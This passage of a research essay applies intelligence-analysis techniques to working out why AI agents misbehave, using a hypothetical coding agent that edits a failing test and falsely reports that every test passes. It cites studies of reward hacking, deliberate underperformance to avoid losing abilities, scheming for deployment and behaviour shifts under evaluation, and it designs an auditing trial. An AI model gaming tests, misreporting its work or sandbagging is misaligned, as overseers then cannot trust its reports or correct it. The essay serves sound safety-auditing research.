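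The reader's explanation and unclear instructions fit all the results in the table equally well. Researchers could try to separate the two by varying how much of the task was left while keeping the instruction to allow shutdown equally clear. If models resisted more when more of the task was left, unclear wording could not explain the difference, and the unfinished task would be a reason for their resistance.

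## Which techniques would help in guessing an AI system's objectives?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the intelligence agencies' techniques help people guess an AI system's objectives. HypoArena gave some of them to language models, but to explain accidents and company finances rather than another model's behaviour. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, come closest to borrowing the agencies' methods. They adapted open-source intelligence and computer-security analysis to detect AI systems that operate outside human control, and interviewed 14 specialists about whether this could work. They profile such a system with a framework that security analysts use for human intruders, but list goals and context among the points where the analogy fails. They focus mainly on detecting such a system rather than explaining its objectives.

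AI researchers have developed a practice that *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls model forensics. *Model Incrimination* describes investigators reading a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then changing its situation to test them. Intelligence analysts have no test nearly as strong. But the hypotheses come mainly from what the model wrote, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that investigators would need another source of hypotheses if models stopped reasoning in readable text. Structured techniques might provide one. Nobody has tried them for this purpose, so any judgment about them has to be inferred from experiments on people and from what researchers have learned about models.

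### A coding agent edits a test

In a hypothetical case, a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that counts the days between two dates, and says that all the tests must pass. One test fails because the function ignores leap years. The agent changes the test's expected answer and reports that every test passes. In its written reasoning, the agent states that the tests have to pass and that changing the expected answer is the quickest way to achieve this.

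Most people would first explain this by saying that the agent's objective is to pass tests, whether or not the program works. There is some evidence for this in real agents. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, which alters programming problems so that no honest program can pass. Leading models often pass anyway, for instance by changing the tests or by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

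A key assumptions check on this explanation might produce the following list.

| Assumption | Hypothesis that opens up without it |
|---|---|
| The agent has one objective | It also wants a working program, but passing tests counts for more |
| The objective is the same in every setting | It cheats only in coding tasks, or only when an honest solution is hard |
| Its stated reasons are its real ones | It is avoiding work, and the need to pass is an excuse |
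| It understood the instruction | It took "all the tests must pass" as permission to change them |

Two studies give evidence against relying on any of the last three. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that agents rarely try to cheat on easy problems, and that more models tend to try on harder ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code aimed at passing it. One model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone and 94% of the time when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An investigator who had watched the model in only one of these settings would have badly misjudged how often it cheated in the other.

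*Why did my model do that?* describes a model that gave misleading reasons for its behavior. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors, and the company's files showed that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model often warned the investors. Ethics was not the reason it cited most often, but removing the ethical content reduced the warnings from 65% of attempts to 35%, a far larger effect than any other single change.

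The assumption about understanding is the most interesting because a simple experiment can test it. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated, while five other models cheated in 65% to 100% of episodes. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests. No model cheated in 280 further episodes, 200 of which involved the five models that had cheated before.

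This suggests that unclear priorities caused much of the cheating, but it does not excuse the agents. In the main experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the contradiction in 95% of cases, judging by their reasoning, but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. An agent that was merely unsure what the user wanted would have had little reason not to disclose it.

### Adding to the list with a generator

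The next step is to build a Multiple Hypotheses Generator. For an AI system, it might ask three questions:

- What does the agent seek: passed tests, the user's approval, less work, or test files that match the program?
- In which settings: everywhere, only in coding tasks, or only in hard ones?
- How could training have produced this: by rewarding it directly, by exposing the model to people who behave this way, or by teaching a habit that was right somewhere else?

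The question about training has no close equivalent in the missile example. It helps rule out aims that nothing in training would have encouraged, and it can suggest new ones. The three questions give 36 combinations of answers. The table shows four of them, followed by two explanations that the grid cannot produce.

| What the agent seeks | Setting | Possible origin in training | What the explanation predicts |
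|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests | All coding tasks | Scores depended on tests passed | It edits tests even when they don't decide whether the work is accepted |
| The user's approval | Everywhere | Raters preferred reports of success | It stops if the user asks for honest reports of failure |
| Less work | Hard tasks | It read about people who cut corners | It edits less often as the bug gets easier to fix |
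| Test files that match the program | All coding tasks | Many old tests really did need updating | It leaves a test alone if the documentation shows the test is right |
| Nothing stable | Varies | Different tasks rewarded different habits | Small changes of wording alter its behaviour in ways no single aim explains |
| What the user wants, but it was confused | Unclear instructions | Training did not settle which instruction comes first | It stops once the user says not to change tests |

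The grid leaves out the last two because it starts with the question of what the agent seeks, just as the missile grid started with the question of who had decided on the halt. An investigator has to add them separately, and also has to state what "no stable objective" predicts, or it will fit whatever the agent does. It is still a serious possibility. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that one part of a network might drive an action while another part represents a negative judgment of it.

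The explanation about matching test files comes from asking about training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that models trained on good behaviour in one setting can carry it into another where it is wrong. A programmer who deliberately changes how a function works should update its tests, and an agent that had learned this might also update the tests after writing a bug. Someone who began by suspecting the agent of cheating would probably not think of this explanation.

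*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case that resembles laziness. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code, but the code already contained many errors, which blocked the change. In 13% of attempts, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when researchers reduced the number of errors. When they asked what someone else should do in that position, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it had apparently not misunderstood the task. It also showed no sign of trying to hide what it had done.

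### What the published lists add

Other people have already listed objectives that an AI system might have. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) listed possible objectives for an imaginary future system called Agent-3, as part of a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay, starts from a simplified coding agent whose reward depends on the number of tests it passes and on a reward model's score. It examines which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces.

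The essay finds three kinds that would do so about equally well. "Fitness-seekers" pursue reward, or something close to it, such as influence after training. "Schemers" want something they can get only if developers deploy them, such as long-term power. "Kludges" are collections of narrower motives and habits that together earn a high reward.

| Candidate for the test edit | Kokotajlo | *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* |
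|---|---|---|
| Passed tests for their own sake | Proxies | Part of a kludge |
| Reward | Reward/reinforcement | Fitness-seeker |
| Power, or a distant goal that needs it | Instrumentally convergent or other goals | Schemer |
| Different aims in different settings | If-else compromise | Kludge |
| A distorted version of its instructions | Unintended version of the written goals | A mistaken belief about what developers want |
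| Nothing stable | Discussed in an appendix | Kludge of habits |
| Confusion on this occasion | Not listed | Treated as a complication |

A proxy is something that correlated with reward during training. Kokotajlo gives the example of a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Passing tests could also be a proxy, because programs that pass their tests usually work.

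The comparison shows a gap in the generator. It drew all its answers about what the agent seeks from the scene itself, so it could not produce the hypothesis that the agent has a distant goal and edits the test because high scores help it get deployed. Given only one edited test, this explanation is much less likely than laziness or confusion, but it would matter far more if true. It belongs on the list for the same reason that Heuer told analysts to keep deception on theirs.

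Kokotajlo leaves confusion off his list because he assumes Agent-3 will misunderstand instructions only about as often as a smart human would. The essay raises a similar possibility in a footnote. Training might teach an agent that developers want it to write the expected answers straight into its code, without teaching it to value those answers for their own sake. Convincing the agent that developers don't want this should then change its behaviour. The sentence Ozer and Nti added roughly tested this, although it could also have stopped an agent that wanted to pass tests but would obey a clear order.

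Kokotajlo also published three forecasters' estimates of how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. They gave if-else compromises 80%, 90% and 80%, so all three doubted that one objective would cover every setting. They disagreed much more about reward, which they gave 50%, 5% and 20%. They gave "other goals" 50%, 90% and 50%, which are not just the probabilities left over from the named goals. Several goals could feature prominently at once, so each forecaster's estimates could add up to more than 100%.

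Agreement between the lists is weak evidence that they are complete, because the people who write such lists read each other's work, and the essay describes itself as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas. A later note, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the model leaves out what happens when an AI system reflects on its own motivations. The generator above leaves this out too, since it has no question about whether an objective changes over time. *From personas to intentions* raises the possibility that ordinary language may not be able to describe some of the structures behind a model's behaviour, in which case no list written in words could include them. Investigators should still read the published lists, but only after writing their own, because a suggestion strongly steered people in the "area X" experiment.

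### Running the agent again

If investigators have saved a coding agent's instructions and files, they can rerun it from an earlier point, remove a circumstance that may have motivated its behavior, and see what it does. An analyst studying Khrushchev in 1962 had no such way to test what he would have done without an American threat to Cuba.

Suppose investigators think the agent was equally likely to be trying to pass the tests, avoiding work or confused (all figures here are invented). They rerun the task with a sentence telling it not to change the tests, and it stops editing them. If the chance of the edits stopping was 30% for an agent trying to pass the tests, 50% for one avoiding work and 95% for a confused one, the probability of confusion rises to 54%. They then remove the sentence and make the bug much easier to fix, and the edits become rare. If the chances of that result were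 10%, 80% and 20%, the probability that the agent was avoiding work rises to 65%, and the probability of confusion falls to 31%. Two short experiments have reversed the order of the leading explanations, which would be rare in intelligence work.

The experiments in *Why did my model do that?* show that this can work well but can also go wrong. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test after reading that developers would remove its abilities if it scored above 50%. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of attempts. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, although the behaviour looked like self-protection. When the researchers rewrote the documents to make clear that the user didn't want a low score, the rate fell to 4.2%.

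A more obvious change had worked much less well. Telling R1 that the aim was to measure its "maximum mathematical capabilities" left the rate at 34.9%, because the model's reasoning often mentioned the sentence and then gave reasons to disregard it. An investigator who had tried only that sentence might have wrongly concluded that confusion was a minor cause.

A change can also alter more than the investigator intended. In another of these experiments, calling a test a casual guessing game reduced cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%, but it also led the model to treat the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. In the coding example, a sentence about not editing tests might make the agent suspect that someone was watching. Investigators therefore need several different changes to test the same assumption, and must read the agent's reasoning to see how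 it interpreted each one.

Investigators can also look for the origin of a behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* studies a harmful behaviour that appeared in the OLMo 2 models without anyone planting it. The researchers ranked training examples by how closely they seemed connected to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and retrained the model. For the coding agent, investigators could search for training tasks that rewarded changing a test. This would help them tell whether the agent was directly rewarded for cheating or learned a habit that was right in other settings. Most outsiders cannot do this because they have no access to a developer's training data.

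A model studied with any of these methods may know it is being watched, a problem that an analyst watching a missile site would recognise. In one audit, Anthropic chose most of its case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was in a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. *Why did my model do that?* distinguishes a model that only notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the investor email might be a test, but it warned investors about as often when it made that remark as when it did not.

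Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being evaluated. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work in which Gemini models realised that an evaluation was designed to detect a particular bad action and deliberately took it. If the coding agent edits tests only in settings that look artificial, its objective may have more to do with doing what it thinks the evaluators expect than with passing tests.

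### Which techniques carry over

How well a technique transfers to AI systems depends on whether the conditions under which the evidence for it was gathered also hold for them. The judgments in this table are inferences rather than research findings.

| Technique | What its value depends on | Does this hold for an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Being able to find out whether an assumption is true | Better than in intelligence work, because investigators can rerun the system |
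| Multiple Hypotheses Generator | Having each part of the true explanation on the grid | Partly, since some aims may have no familiar name |
| Premortem and "what if?" analysis | Knowing how similar cases turned out | Increasingly, as researchers publish more cases |
| Brainstorming in writing | Contributors who know different things | Yes for a mixed team, but doubtful for copies of one model |
| Devil's advocacy | A dissenter whom colleagues take seriously | Unknown for AI dissenters |
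| Role-play | Possibly a psychology that players share with the subject | Doubtful |
| ACH | Having the true explanation on the list | No better than in intelligence work |

The key assumptions check looks the most promising for the effort it takes, although nobody seems to have tested it in a controlled experiment, even with people. People bring many assumptions about minds when they first encounter an AI system. Some are reasonable for a colleague but not for a model, such as the assumption that it has the same aims at work and elsewhere. Experiments can also test the assumptions that the check identifies in an AI system, whereas the analysts who doubted Saddam's motives in 2002 could test very little.

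Role-play is much harder to defend, because in the experiments people predicted the decisions of other people. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers some support for extending the technique to AI, since models learn first from a vast amount of human writing, so human-like concepts may shape their motivations. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten worrying behaviours that had more benign explanations, and a human player would have struggled to think of some of those explanations. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made up search results after finding planted articles that defamed Anthropic. It had mistaken the articles for an attempt to hijack its instructions, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

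Ozer and Nti took their hypotheses from theories of human crime, which predicted that agents would cheat more under pressure and less if a human auditor reviewed their changes. Neither effect remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. Human analogies may therefore be a reasonable source of candidates but a poor guide to which one is true. An investigator who has the model also has little need for a person to play its role, because the model can repeat the task a thousand times. Role-play would be more useful if the developer had deactivated the model, as OpenAI had done with most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

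People got more from a colleague who really disagreed than from one assigned to argue a position, and copies of the same model may not really disagree. Telling one copy to argue that the coding agent was confused only produces a devil's advocate. Vaid's agents readily copied code from their teammates, which suggests that copies that can see one another's work might also settle on the same explanation, though copying code is not the same as adopting a theory. A team could ask several different models and several people for private opinions, then bring together those who disagree. AI systems also might not discount an assigned argument as people do, but nobody seems to have checked.

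Team A/Team B would need an extra safeguard. *Research agenda interpretive debate* warns that someone with unlimited computing power could find evidence for any interpretation of a model, because models are so sensitive to how people question them. A team assigned to show that the coding agent is a schemer could run a million variations and present the ten worst-looking results. The paper proposes tracking how the support for each interpretation grows as both sides search more. A simpler precaution would be to make each team report every variation it tried.

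Brainstorming and premortems both draw on what people already know. For the coding agent, a useful group would include someone who designed its training tasks, someone who maintains test files and someone who has investigated other models. Each would list hypotheses alone. The group could then imagine learning a year later that passing tests was not the agent's objective, and ask what it had been doing. Reading the ten benign explanations would be good preparation, since someone who has read about the planted articles can recall them when another model does something odd.

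ACH cannot supply the missing explanation, and neither can newer systems that keep several explanations open. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) describes one in which a language model proposes combinations of causes and the system delays a conclusion until the evidence is strong enough for the stakes. The paper states that the system assumes a library containing the causes at work, or parts from which to build them. An ACH matrix could still help investigators choose what to try next if its rows listed possible reruns instead of past evidence. They could then start with the rerun for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most.

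### A trial with known objectives

Researchers could test these inferences by building models that all edit tests, each for a different known reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a smaller version with two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake. A full trial might use a dozen models, including some that aim to get tests to pass or to avoid work, some that have learned to update old tests, and some that believe the user allowed the change. At least one should have no consistent aim, so that auditors cannot assume every model has one.

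Each auditor would receive a transcript of one model editing a test, and access to the model. The researchers would randomly assign auditors to three groups:

- The technique group spends 30 minutes on an assumptions check and a generator, then two hours investigating.
- The free-thinking group has the same two and a half hours, with 30 minutes at the start to think of explanations in any way they like.
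- The extra-time group spends all two and a half hours investigating.

If the technique group did better than the free-thinking group, the improvement would come from the procedure itself rather than from the pause for thought. Comparison with the extra-time group shows whether auditors would have gained more by asking the model more questions, since a busy company has to choose between using the technique and doing more questioning.

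Each participant would submit up to ten explanations before discarding any, with a probability for each and for a catch-all covering everything else. Judges who didn't know which group a participant was in would check whether any explanation matched the true one, using a standard of detail set in advance. For example, "It wants to pass the tests" should not count as a match if the model pursues that goal only when the honest solution is hard. The researchers would report results for generating explanations separately from results for evaluating them.

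All the groups would also need the same starting information. In auditing games described in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), effective methods for language models required some hint about the kind of behaviour to look for. The transcript provides a hint here, but it must not give the answer away. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* advises against settings in which the model's reasoning immediately suggests one dominant explanation, which would be a sensible rule for choosing transcripts.

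The trial would need about 170 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 35% to 50%. Detecting a rise to only 40% would take nearly 1,500 in each group. AI auditors could run that many, and the 56 models built by Sheshadri and colleagues could serve for a pilot, although newer auditors may have read about those models' hidden behaviours during training. The researchers should use several kinds of AI auditor, because the techniques in HypoArena helped some models and hurt others. A smaller group of human auditors would show whether the results apply to people.

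Planted objectives may not resemble accidental ones, and when an objective is accidental, researchers have no known answer to check their guesses against. They can still check whether an explanation of a real model's behaviour predicts what the model does next. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, recommends judging accounts of a model's decisions by how well they predict its behaviour in settings not used to develop them. Anthropic has tested explanations in a related way, by asking how small changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Auditors of a real coding agent could forecast how often it will edit tests in 20 new situations, including some where the test is wrong, some where the bug is trivial and some where the user has forbidden any changes.
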